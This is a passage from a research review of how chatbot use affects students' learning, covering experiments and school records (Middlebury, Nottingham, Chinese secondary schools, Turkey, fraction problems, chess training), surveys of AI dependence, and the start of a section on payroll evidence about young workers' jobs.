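Automation users handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they wrote slightly worse essays than students who had never had AI. They also lost their lead on the test. Augmentation users wrote ordinary essays the first time but kept most of what they had learned.

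Contractor and Reyes explain this with a simple model. A student who writes her own essay has two reasons to read carefully, to learn about the topic and to improve the essay. If ChatGPT writes the essay, only the first reason remains, so she reads and writes less. The time records fit this account, since automation users spent about a third less time reading and searching than augmentation users.

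This explanation is plausible, but the Middlebury evidence for it is weak. The experiment randomly assigned access to AI, but students chose how to use it. Those who had ChatGPT write the essay may have been less interested in the topic, and so would have forgotten it sooner even without AI. Five of the seven automation users were also men, compared with about a quarter of the augmentation users, and the seven knew more about their topic at the start.

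Seven students are also too few to conclude much from. The automation users' result on the second test has a margin of error of about 0.8 SD either way, so the true figure could be a large loss or a fair-sized gain. The result also depends on how students are classified. For the July version, Contractor and Reyes had an AI model label the conversations, and it counted 32% of AI users as automation users instead of 9%. With those labels, automation users were still 0.19 SD ahead on the test a week later, though their advantage in essay quality had disappeared.

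Students usually choose how they use AI, but an experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning them different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that did this. In four of them, steering learners towards augmentation raised their later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. Two of the four took place in secondary schools, where one gave pupils a chatbot that offered hints instead of answers and the other required them to take notes as well as use AI. In the fifth experiment, students learned no more from a specially designed AI tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. The sixth, by Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, is the most useful comparison with Middlebury.

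### An experiment with Esperanto

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, more than twice as many as at Middlebury. According to its preregistered plan, *AI in the Classroom* (2024), the experiment took place at the University of Nottingham. Students spent 15 minutes on a written Esperanto lesson, chosen here as an invented language that few people know, and about 20 minutes on practice questions. They then took a test without notes or other help.

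Franco and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups for the practice. One group could browse the web but not use AI, a second had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and written advice on how to learn with it. The advice encouraged students to ask for examples and follow-up explanations instead of just looking for answers. The researchers expected students with advice to do better than those without AI, and students with ChatGPT but no advice to do worse.

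Franco and colleagues found no overall effect of AI on test performance, even though students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. The students who relied on AI most, by pasting the practice questions into the chatbot, got through more questions but did worse on the test.

The payments may have encouraged pasting. Students could earn £7 for answering at least 20 practice questions correctly, and up to £15 for correct answers on the test. University courses that give marks for homework create a similar temptation, since a student can earn those marks with little effort but then do worse in the exam.

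Students chose whether to paste, so this result has the same weakness as the one at Middlebury. Those who pasted may have been less interested in Esperanto to begin with. The written advice provides a better test, because students were randomly assigned to receive it. According to Contractor and Reyes, the advice reduced pasting but did not raise test scores. Either it changed behavior too little to affect scores, or pasting is partly a sign that a student would have done badly anyway.

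Women with high grades gained the most from AI with advice and pasted the least. For men and for students with lower grades, the effects were weaker and sometimes negative. Franco and colleagues had predicted in their plan that high-achieving women would benefit most, which makes the finding more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But they also warned in the plan that the sample was small for such a detailed comparison. In the July version of the Middlebury paper, Contractor and Reyes similarly found almost no gain among the quarter of students with the lowest grades (0.05 SD) and more among the rest (0.19 to 0.29 SD). If this pattern is real, AI could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

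The Middlebury and Nottingham results are not far apart, even though AI helped at Middlebury and not at Nottingham. The margin of error at Middlebury allows for a true gain on the first test of as little as 0.04 SD, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The tasks also differed. A student learning about carbon capture mainly needs to understand an explanation, which a chatbot can supply. Learning a language takes practice, which students miss if they let the chatbot answer the practice questions.

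### What students expected

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much difference AI makes. After the second test, those who had worked without AI estimated that it would have raised their score by 25.5 points. The actual gain was 3.9. Some may have imagined using ChatGPT during the test, but their estimate was still far too high. Students in the AI group estimated their own gain at 3.0 points, close to the actual figure.

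Individual students may still be unable to tell how much AI has taught them, because an average can be accurate even if most of the guesses behind it are wrong. When students rated their own knowledge just before the first test, the AI group's ratings were no higher than the other group's, although it went on to score better. Students have little to go on because they can't see how much they would have learned without AI. The British students who told HEPI that they learn more with AI, or more without it, have the same problem.

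When students explained in their own words how AI affects learning, most described both benefits and harms. In 55% of the answers, students said the effect depends on how one uses it. The most common harm was taking a shortcut (43%) and the most common benefit was getting explanations (40%). Students therefore drew the same distinction between augmentation and automation as the researchers. Knowing the distinction does not stop them from automating their work, since a student with a deadline may have a chatbot write her essay even if she knows she will learn nothing from it.

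### What a short experiment can miss

Students in the Middlebury experiment had 35 minutes and nothing else to do with the time. Outside the laboratory, many students use AI to save time. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that whether these students learn more depends on how long they study as well as how much they learn per hour.

A week after the session, students without AI scored about 19 points more than they had at the start, and students with AI about 23 points more. The students with AI therefore learned roughly 20% more in the same time. If learning is proportional to time spent, a student with AI could cut her study time by about 17% and still learn as much as before. If she halved it, she would learn only about 60% as much. So the gain in the experiment could become a loss in a real course if students with AI studied much less, even if ChatGPT explained things just as well.

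Some evidence suggests that students do cut their study time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students finished work faster and learned less, based on millions of records from a commercial maths platform covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. According to FutureEd, an education policy organisation, the changes appeared only in problems that are easy to hand to AI, grew steadily for nearly three years and disappeared when students were supervised. The researchers had no record of who used AI, but it is difficult to think of another cause that fits all three patterns.

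The laboratory setting also discouraged automation. Two staff members were in the room, the test results affected the prize draw, and the essay was the only piece of work due that day. Only seven of the AI users had the AI do the whole task. A student with three deadlines in one week has far more reason to do so, particularly if the essay counts towards her degree and nobody will test her on it afterwards.

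Contractor and Reyes also chose the topics and essay questions, and wrote a clear introduction to each topic. University students often have to find their own sources and work out what the question should be, and a chatbot could do this for them too. The experiment did not test whether they would then lose those skills.

The experiment also could not show how gaps in knowledge build up. Each topic stood alone, so a student who forgot what CRISPR does suffered no consequences. In a degree, later courses depend on earlier ones. A student who has a chatbot do her first-year statistics exercises may not notice any harm until the second year, when she can't follow a lecture that assumes she understood them.

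The Middlebury students were also unusually strong, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4, and the college is small and selective. If weaker students gain less from AI, as the July version suggests, the average gain elsewhere could be smaller. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones could change the result in either direction.

A better experiment would give some students AI for a year or more and test all of them without it at the end. No such trial has followed university students through a degree. The nearest evidence comes from secondary schools in China. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that pupils there who used AI got better homework marks but worse exam marks, and that the full drop in exam marks took about two years to appear.

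## Chinese secondary schools: better homework, worse exams

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) comes closer than any experiment to showing how years of AI use affect learning, but it studied schoolchildren, not university students. It analysed 30 months of marks, up to June 2025, for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China. The county has more than a million people and an annual output per person of just under $6,000.

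After pupils began using AI, their homework marks rose by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell by 30%, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years did 24% worse in the high school entrance exam and 18% worse in the university entrance exam.

### How the researchers tracked AI use

Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI. In June 2025 the county's education bureau asked them whether they used it and, if so, in which month they had started. About 80% said they did. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps before answering, but the researchers could not check whether they had. The most popular tools were general Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

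The bureau also supplied exam results and records from the online homework platform. The platform logs when a pupil opens an assignment and when she submits it, and the researchers counted the interval as homework time. In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, a note accompanying a podcast on the study, Henkel (2026) lists this indirect measure among the study's limitations. Breaks for meals, for example, lengthen the recorded time, but pupils also took such breaks before they had chatbots, so this cannot easily explain why the time fell.

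Because pupils started using AI at different times, the researchers could make a separate difference-in-differences comparison for each starting month. For those who started in January 2025, they took the change in marks since December and subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who had not used AI by June 2025.

The researchers set the average mark of pupils not using AI at 100, so all changes in marks are percentages of that average. If the actual exam average is 70 out of 100, a 20% fall lowers a typical user's mark by 14, to 56.

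### How large the losses are

The loss in monthly exam marks built up over about six months and then levelled off. It was 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would put an average pupil below about 92% of those who do not use AI. The figure is this high partly because each monthly mark is an average over seven to nine subjects. Pupils who are weak in one subject are often stronger in another, so averages are less spread out than marks in a single subject. In maths alone the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still several times the effects, good or bad, in most experiments on AI and learning. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares the 1.4 SD loss with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI-based tutoring in Nigeria.

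The entrance exams cover several years of work, while the monthly exams test recent lessons. If a pupil started using AI in January 2025, it could have harmed only one term's learning before the entrance exams in June.

| Exam in June 2025 | Loss among all AI users | Loss after two years or more of use |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 9, monthly exam | 14% | 21% |
| Grade 9, high-school entrance exam | 7% | 24% |
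| Grade 12, monthly exam | 11% | 14% |
| Grade 12, university entrance exam | 7% | 18% |

The figures in the last column need the most caution. They come from pupils who said they had started using AI by June 2023, when few had. China had banned ChatGPT, although some pupils got round the ban, and Doubao did not launch until August 2023. One group said they started in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, yet their monthly exam marks were already about 25% lower in early 2023. They may have used an earlier tool, but it is hard to see how it could have lowered their marks so much so quickly, and many may have got the date wrong.

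The results for later users are easier to believe. Pupils who started in January 2025, when capable Chinese chatbots were spreading fast, had lost about 16% after five months. Strömberg and colleagues think the loss has shrunk since 2023 because pupils or teachers are adapting.

### Were the users already slipping?

Falling marks do not seem to have led pupils to take up AI. Over the ten months before adoption, the marks of pupils who adopted AI moved in step with those of pupils who never did, and the two averages were only about 0.2% apart. The grade 12 pupils who later used AI had also scored the same as their classmates in the high-school entrance exam of June 2022.

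A sudden misfortune is harder to rule out as the cause. A pupil who falls ill could start using AI in the same month that her marks begin to drop, so there would be no earlier decline to find. The World Bank article gives the example of children whose achievement drops because their parents leave to work elsewhere in China. Strömberg and colleagues therefore checked how often marks fall sharply without AI, and found only five non-users whose average fell by more than 20% in six months. Misfortunes that severe are far too rare to explain an average loss of 20% among most of a county's teenagers, though smaller ones may have added a little to it.

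The exams could also have changed, since teachers write and mark the monthly ones. In county-wide exams, where every school gets the same questions, the loss was 23%. Henkel objects that the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. This objection matters less for the entrance exams, because provincial panels set them and mark them anonymously.

Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported using it for five hours or more lost 30%. This pattern would appear if AI caused the losses, but also if the least interested pupils used AI the most.

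### Homework done too fast

Pupils without AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, and those who took longer did better in both homework and exams. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes and half in under 45. The fastest got very high homework marks, about what chatbots score on similar questions, but very low exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues call this kind of automation "homework outsourcing".

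AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, and they got better homework marks. They were roughly average pupils before they started using AI, so prior ability does not explain why their exam results did not suffer. They may have used AI to check their work or explain a step. But they chose how long to work, and the researchers note that stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn with AI could also explain the difference. Requiring every pupil to spend an hour on homework might not help those who do not know how to use the time.

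The study is also poor evidence that AI helped anyone learn, since the careful users did no better in exams than pupils without AI. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay strongly opposed to AI in schools, adds that the most diligent users were very rare. Strömberg told its author by email that among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, only four spent more than 65 minutes on homework.

Pupils saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, 5% to 6% of their total study time, but their exam marks fell by 20%. It is not clear why losing so little homework time did so much harm. Strömberg and colleagues point to research showing that answering questions is one of the most effective ways to learn and also helps people absorb new material. They suspect that pupils who outsource their weekend homework do the same with smaller tasks that the platform does not record.

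Homework marks hid the fall in exam marks. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest homework marks tended to do worst in exams. Each teacher also saw only one subject, in which a fall of 20% is not so unusual. The researchers estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4% by June 2024, but by 9.9% a year later, after many more pupils had started using it.

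### The Turkish experiment

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of pupils choosing for themselves whether to use AI. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkish high schools to practise maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version programmed to give hints without revealing the answer, or without AI. All the pupils then took an exam unaided.

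Pupils who practised with the plain chatbot solved 48% more problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more, and their exam scores matched those of pupils who had practised without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, concludes that pupils tried to use the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

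The experiment is good evidence that withholding answers prevents most of the harm. It is less encouraging about how much a tutor adds, because pupils with one solved more than twice as many problems but learned no more from them. Hints, like answers, may reduce how much pupils think for themselves.

A better tutor might do more. Strömberg and colleagues cite a study of first-year physics at Harvard in which students learned more, and in less time, with an AI tutor designed on teaching principles than in an active-learning class. The result comes from a university, but the students were highly motivated and had a tool made for their course. Tutoring apps in China are often free or cheap, yet most pupils in the county still preferred general chatbots that gave them the answer. Even if a university builds an excellent tutor, it can't easily stop students with deadlines from using ChatGPT instead.

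The Turkish loss appeared within one 90-minute session, while in China the loss in maths was small in the first month and took six months to reach 22%. Strömberg and colleagues think this is because the Turkish chatbot came loaded with the practice questions, so pupils could get answers from it at once. The Chinese pupils had to work out how to get a general chatbot to do their homework.

### What may carry over to universities

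Both studies are about school pupils, and their figures should not be applied to undergraduates. Chinese pupils spend about 35 hours a week in class and do homework that closely resembles the next exam, while undergraduates have far fewer classes and may write essays on topics that no exam will cover. In a short supervised session at Middlebury, undergraduates with AI learned slightly more than those without it.

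The mechanism is more likely to carry over, since a student of any age who skips the practice misses what it would have taught. Undergraduates do skip it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Subjects with a lot of reading and writing are not necessarily safer than maths. In China, the largest losses were in social sciences such as politics and geography, averaging 27%, compared with 17% in English and 9% in Chinese.

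In the Chinese results, pupils in grades 7 to 9 lost 24% and those in grades 10 to 12 lost 17%. Teachers told the researchers that the older pupils had more supervised work and were more restricted in using AI, so the smaller loss may not mean that older students cope better. If supervision protected them, undergraduates, who have little of it, could be more exposed than either group.

It is also unclear which students are most at risk. The top third of Chinese pupils lost 24% and the bottom third 16%, whereas stronger students at Middlebury and Nottingham appeared to gain more from AI. Strong pupils in China may have had more to lose by giving up their homework.

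### Long-run evidence on university students

The best long-run evidence that includes college students comes from ALEKS, the American maths platform whose records showed students working faster but learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares the time students spent on word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, with the time they spent on problems that require them to read and adjust a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. There was no clear change among ten-year-olds.

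To find out whether students knew less as a result, the researchers used a placement test that more than 400 American colleges and universities give new students. Software chooses most of the questions to suit the student's level, so the researchers analysed only the one question in 30 that it picks at random. In supervised sittings, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. In unsupervised sittings the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same rate to about 74%.

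This reversal is difficult to explain without AI, because a change in school maths teaching would have affected both kinds of sitting in the same way. The size of the loss is much less certain. The estimate rests on 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. The researchers also measured study time in a different group of students from those who took the test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although a finding that students learn less from online maths problems is unfavourable to the product.

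New students take the placement test before their first college maths course, so some of the missing knowledge probably dates from high school. If so, universities may be admitting students with larger gaps than before, as well as creating new ones. The lead researcher, Sina Rismanchian, told FutureEd that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything", but this is a guess because the study covers only maths.

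Records from inside universities are more reassuring. At the Midwestern university whose grades hardly changed, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also looked at how well students said they understood their courses. In courses with more unsupervised work, any change in reported understanding was small and depended on how the researchers allowed for the pandemic. But students may misjudge how much they have learned. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the Turkish pupils who did worse in the exam did not think they had learned less.

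The Israeli grade records are stronger evidence because they include courses in which AI could not help. In those courses, Hausman and colleagues found a 0.5-point drop among second-year students who had started with AI available. The drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a loss of up to about 1.2 points. Because only about a quarter of students used AI in the first year after ChatGPT's release, the loss among users could have been nearly five points. A loss as large as the Chinese one would be about 17 points.

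The Israeli students had used early chatbots for a year at most, and lecturers could have hidden a general decline by setting easier exams or marking more generously. Hausman and colleagues are now linking the university's records to tax data to see how these students fare once they have jobs.

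## Experiments on dependence: what happens when the AI is taken away

School records can show that pupils who use AI do worse in exams, but not whether they depend on it. The Chinese pupils may have skipped practice they could have resumed at any time. To test for dependence, researchers have to take the AI away and see how people manage.

Researchers also have to define dependence. It can mean using AI often, doing worse without it, or using it more than one thinks one should. A student who has ChatGPT quiz her every evening may do better in the exam as a result. Another who opens it only once a month, for the statistics exercises she never learned to do, is stuck without it. A third who could easily write his own essays may still feel that he hands too many of them to a chatbot. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning*,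 point out that measures of how often students use AI do not show whether it supports their work.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most research on dependence relies on questionnaires. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use", 20 of them on university students. Almost all were surveys, and most questioned people only once. The label covered compulsive use that resembles an addiction, handing too much thinking to AI, and emotional attachment to a chatbot. Some researchers studying dependence defined it as addiction, others as over-reliance, and at least four teams gave no definition. The survey questions often did not match the definitions, so two studies that report "AI dependence" may have measured different things.

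*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more careful questionnaires, tested on two samples of 400 students. Students rate 22 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), covering emotional dependence, functional dependence (needing AI to get tasks done), cognitive dependence (letting it do the thinking) and loss of control. An average of 3.5 or more counts as high dependence, and 2.5 to 3.49 as moderate. A student who gives the middle answer to every question is therefore classed as moderately dependent, which seems too strict.

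Wu and colleagues treat loss of control separately because a student can use AI intensively for one project without being dependent on it. They adapted their statements about loss of control from phone addiction scales. In one, students say they have tried to use AI less but have "never succeeded for long", which is a good test of unwanted use. But their first draft also included "Using AI to assist my studies makes me feel calm and relaxed", which could be true of a student who works well without it.

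Other scales raise similar doubts. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* uses five statements modelled on psychiatric criteria for compulsive behaviour, including one about worrying about falling behind without AI. Many of the American students who feel they have to use AI because their peers do would presumably agree with that statement, but their worry is about competition. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful idea. Critics say there is too little evidence that AI use disrupts people's lives in the way an addiction does.

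Even a perfect questionnaire could not show that dependence on AI causes weak study habits, because the same correlation would appear if weak study habits caused the dependence. Wu and colleagues describe over-reliance on AI as weakening students' self-regulation, their ability to plan and control their own work. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country instead think over-reliance largely depends on how well students already organise themselves, according to AlphaGalileo's *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence*.

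A third factor could also produce a link between AI dependence and late work, just as students who would cheat anyway may be more likely to use AI every day. PsyPost's *Too much ChatGPT* describes research in which more conscientious students used AI less and got better grades. Less conscientious students might therefore score high on dependence and hand in work late, even if AI did not cause the lateness. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency*, a survey in the Chinese city of Changde, links dependency to procrastination and self-regulation, but notes that its data cannot establish which came first.

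Overlapping questions can also create a correlation. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* compares dependence with self-efficacy, which is students' confidence that they can do their academic work. One of its nine questions about dependence is about feeling less confident without AI's confirmation, so part of any correlation between the two scores comes from this overlap.

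### Fraction problems with and without AI

Researchers can avoid these problems by giving AI to randomly chosen people and then removing it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. The participants were paid online volunteers recruited through Prolific, not a sample of students.

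In the first experiment, 354 people did 12 increasingly difficult fraction problems. One group had an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem. The researchers had already given it the problem and the solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other group worked alone. Both groups then did three more problems without AI. Participants could skip problems, and they saw the correct solution when they got one wrong.

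Participants lost access to the AI without warning, although the instructions had said that ChatGPT would not be available for some problems. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants could guess without penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. The third, with 201 people, used SAT-style reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three questions, which everyone answered without AI.

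| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer problems afterwards and skipped more. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment, which was the largest.

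The first experiment is much weaker evidence than its 17-point gap suggests. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. But people with AI could meet the first requirement by copying answers, however bad they were at fractions. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 with AI. If those 43 would have solved one in ten of the final problems, including them would lower their group's score from 74% to 57%, and the gap would nearly disappear. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

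In the second experiment, the researchers first gave everyone three easy problems without AI and used them to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the people without AI a panel of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the chatbot. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points (0.20 SD), or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. This is the best estimate for fractions.

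The gap includes both wrong answers and skipped problems, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%. In the reading experiment the figures were about 83% and 90%. So people who had used AI seem to have been a little less successful when they tried, and some seem to have stopped trying. This split is rough, though, because those who skipped a problem might well have got it wrong.

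### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| How people used AI | Number | Solved without AI afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

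People who used AI for hints did about as well as people who had never had it, and most of the loss was among those who used it to get answers. This fits the Turkish experiment, in which a tutor that gave hints did almost no harm.

As at Middlebury, people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove cause. The 37 who ignored it worked alone, like the control group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. The AI cannot have caused that difference, so these 37 must have been more able, more determined or luckier. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less determined to begin with. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but so short a test is weak evidence of who would give up on a hard one.

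### Lost ability, lost practice or annoyance

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up. People who get answers in seconds may start to feel that ordinary work takes too long. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do unaided, and so may be less confident about trying.

A simpler explanation is that the control group had practised. They had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and seen the solutions to those they got wrong. One of the three final problems had appeared earlier in the session, so people who had worked it out for themselves could have remembered the answer. The experiments had no group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated, so we can't tell whether AI made people worse at fractions or only kept them from practising. The difference may matter little to a student, who will find the exam just as hard whether she has lost a skill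 or never built it up.

Annoyance could also play a part. According to a comment under Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), a blog post by a university teacher, people who earn a flat fee have good reason to finish as fast as possible and little reason to start thinking when they suddenly lose the tool. Everyone earned the same fee, so pay alone can't explain why the AI group skipped more, but only that group had got used to earning it with almost no effort. A student who loses ChatGPT the night before a deadline has much more reason to persevere than someone with three fraction problems left in a $3.40 task.

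The experiments also lasted only about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the AI. The effect might wear off within the hour, or build up over years of daily use. The researchers say only longer studies could settle this, and the chess study is one of the few.

### Twelve weeks of chess

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD worked with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who also ran the Turkish school experiment. They recruited 216 chess club members, about half of them aged 18 or younger, to train at home for 12 weeks on a purpose-built website. All had trained in chess for at least a year beforehand. Participants received $10 and could earn up to $150 in bonuses, according to Glessmer.

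The players practised against a chess engine set to their own level. When they reached a position with one best move, the website alerted them but did not show the move. After they moved, it confirmed their choice or showed them the better move and explained it. The researchers randomly gave one of the two groups a button that revealed the best move at any time. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes this button as the only difference between the groups.

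In tests without AI, players without the button improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, and players with it improved by 30%. The gap remained when the researchers tested them again weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Hamsa Bastani's business school.

The button helped people win practice games at first. But the other group kept improving, and by the end of the training they played as well without the button as its users did with it, as Poulidis explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Button users asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 in the last.

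Players with the button also played 24% fewer practice games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. Their actual gain was 30%, which suggests that they also learned less from each game. The harm came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference, presumably because players have little to learn from very easy positions and cannot yet solve very hard ones.

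Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but they still lost something. Stronger players lost no less than beginners.

This is much better evidence of lasting harm than the fraction experiments, because the players wanted to improve, trained for three months and took a later test. The study compares two ways of providing help, and help at set moments was clearly better than help on request. It does not show that AI is bad for chess players, because both groups had AI tips and nobody trained on the website without them. Glessmer reports that both groups learned more than players who were not in the study, although those players were not chosen at random and may have been less keen.

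Chess also differs from most university work because a computer can find the best move in a position, while an essay question has many good answers. The chess results are therefore most likely to apply to courses with clear right answers, such as mathematics, programming and physics. Glessmer suggests that students could learn more from AI that offers points to consider, as a fellow student might, than from AI that supplies the solution.

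### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The chess players used the button more as the weeks went by, even though they knew it was bad for them. Many said it made training less rewarding, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on".

Physics students report something similar. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) asked 53 first-year physics majors at Virginia Tech, in the US, how often they used AI for various purposes and how often they thought students should use it "to best foster learning". Of these students, 53% used AI to get solutions to problems more often than they thought best, and 4% used it less often. By contrast, 59% said they should use AI more to generate practice problems.

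Before any teaching on the subject, 81% of students agreed that relying too much on AI for coursework could make them dependent on it. Even so, half were getting solutions from it at least once a week. Most agreed that they would use AI because it is more convenient than visiting a lecturer's office hours (71%) or because of deadline pressure (65%). The survey was anonymous and teachers left the room while students answered, but some students may still have understated their use.

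O'Brien and colleagues then taught a two-session lesson on AI. Students learned from a chatbot how to solve a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch when its source or the listener moves. Nearly all got it right, and most rated their understanding at seven or more out of ten. They then tried a related problem with their notes but no AI, and most got it wrong. The exercise shows how easily students can mistake a correct answer for understanding. It cannot show that the chatbot taught badly, because the second problem needed a different formula and there was no comparison group taught by a human.

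After the lesson, 88% of students agreed that AI help could give them false confidence, up from 58%. The share who used AI for solutions more than they thought best rose from 53% to 75%. Students had little time to change their habits, so they had probably lowered their idea of how much use was good for them. O'Brien and colleagues did not check whether students used AI less in the following months. Only 42 students answered the second survey, and their anonymous answers could not be matched with the first, so some of the change may be due to which students dropped out.

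Students were already worried about dependence in 2023–24. In *From Support to Dependency*, Melchior and Farinosi (2026) asked 1,347 Italian students between October 2023 and March 2024 about the disadvantages of ChatGPT and similar tools. Risks to thinking and learning were the most common answer, at 29.6% of the disadvantages named. British students' use of AI for assessed work has nearly doubled since then. These findings come from different countries, but they show no sign that early worries slowed students' adoption of AI.

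A gap between belief and behaviour isn't always a failure of self-control. A student with two deadlines may rightly decide that finishing both essays matters more this week than learning from either. O'Brien and colleagues asked how much use was best for learning, but students care about other things too. Their 53% therefore includes students who had made a sensible trade-off as well as students who regretted what they were doing.

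The chess study comes closer to separating the two. When the researchers asked button users how they would like to train in future, the most popular answer, from 40%, was with no tips at all. Glessmer takes this to mean they would rather not face the temptation. The choice was hypothetical, and some may just have preferred to play without interruptions. But people who were happy with the trade they had made would have little reason to give up the button.

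Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many they can request. The chess experiment did not test either idea, and a student who is tired of waiting can open another chatbot. A limit is more likely to work if the student chooses it herself, such as finishing a first attempt before opening ChatGPT. Even so, the chess players did not keep to their good intentions for the full 12 weeks.

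## The payroll study of young workers: are students right to fear for their jobs?

Students who depend on AI may struggle when they start work, and many also fear that AI will leave fewer jobs for them. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, held in-depth discussions with more than 170 students for a 2025 report, and employability was their biggest concern. They feared that AI would disrupt the market for entry-level jobs and devalue the skills they already had, according to Jisc's *Students worried about the impact of AI on future employability*. They also worried that they would not learn the AI skills that employers want.

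The Global Undergraduate Awards, an international prize scheme, surveyed undergraduates in June 2026. AI concerned 55% of them, up from 48% a year earlier. Only social and economic inequality concerned more, at 62% (Kitson, 2026, *AI jumps to second-biggest concern for undergraduates around the world*). The 55% includes every kind of worry about AI, but the scheme's chair, Jim Barry, said that students' main concern was the jobs market. Few students seem to expect work to disappear, since 84% in the Dartmouth survey thought that AI would change jobs rather than eliminate them.

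### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), analyses records from January 2021 to June 2026 for a fixed set of these firms, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million people in any month. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version unless stated otherwise.

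The payroll study measured each occupation's exposure to AI using ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 of how easily a language model could do the occupation's tasks, then sorted occupations into five groups from least to most exposed. Software developers and receptionists are in the highly exposed groups, while cleaners and manual labourers are among the least exposed.

| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
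|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

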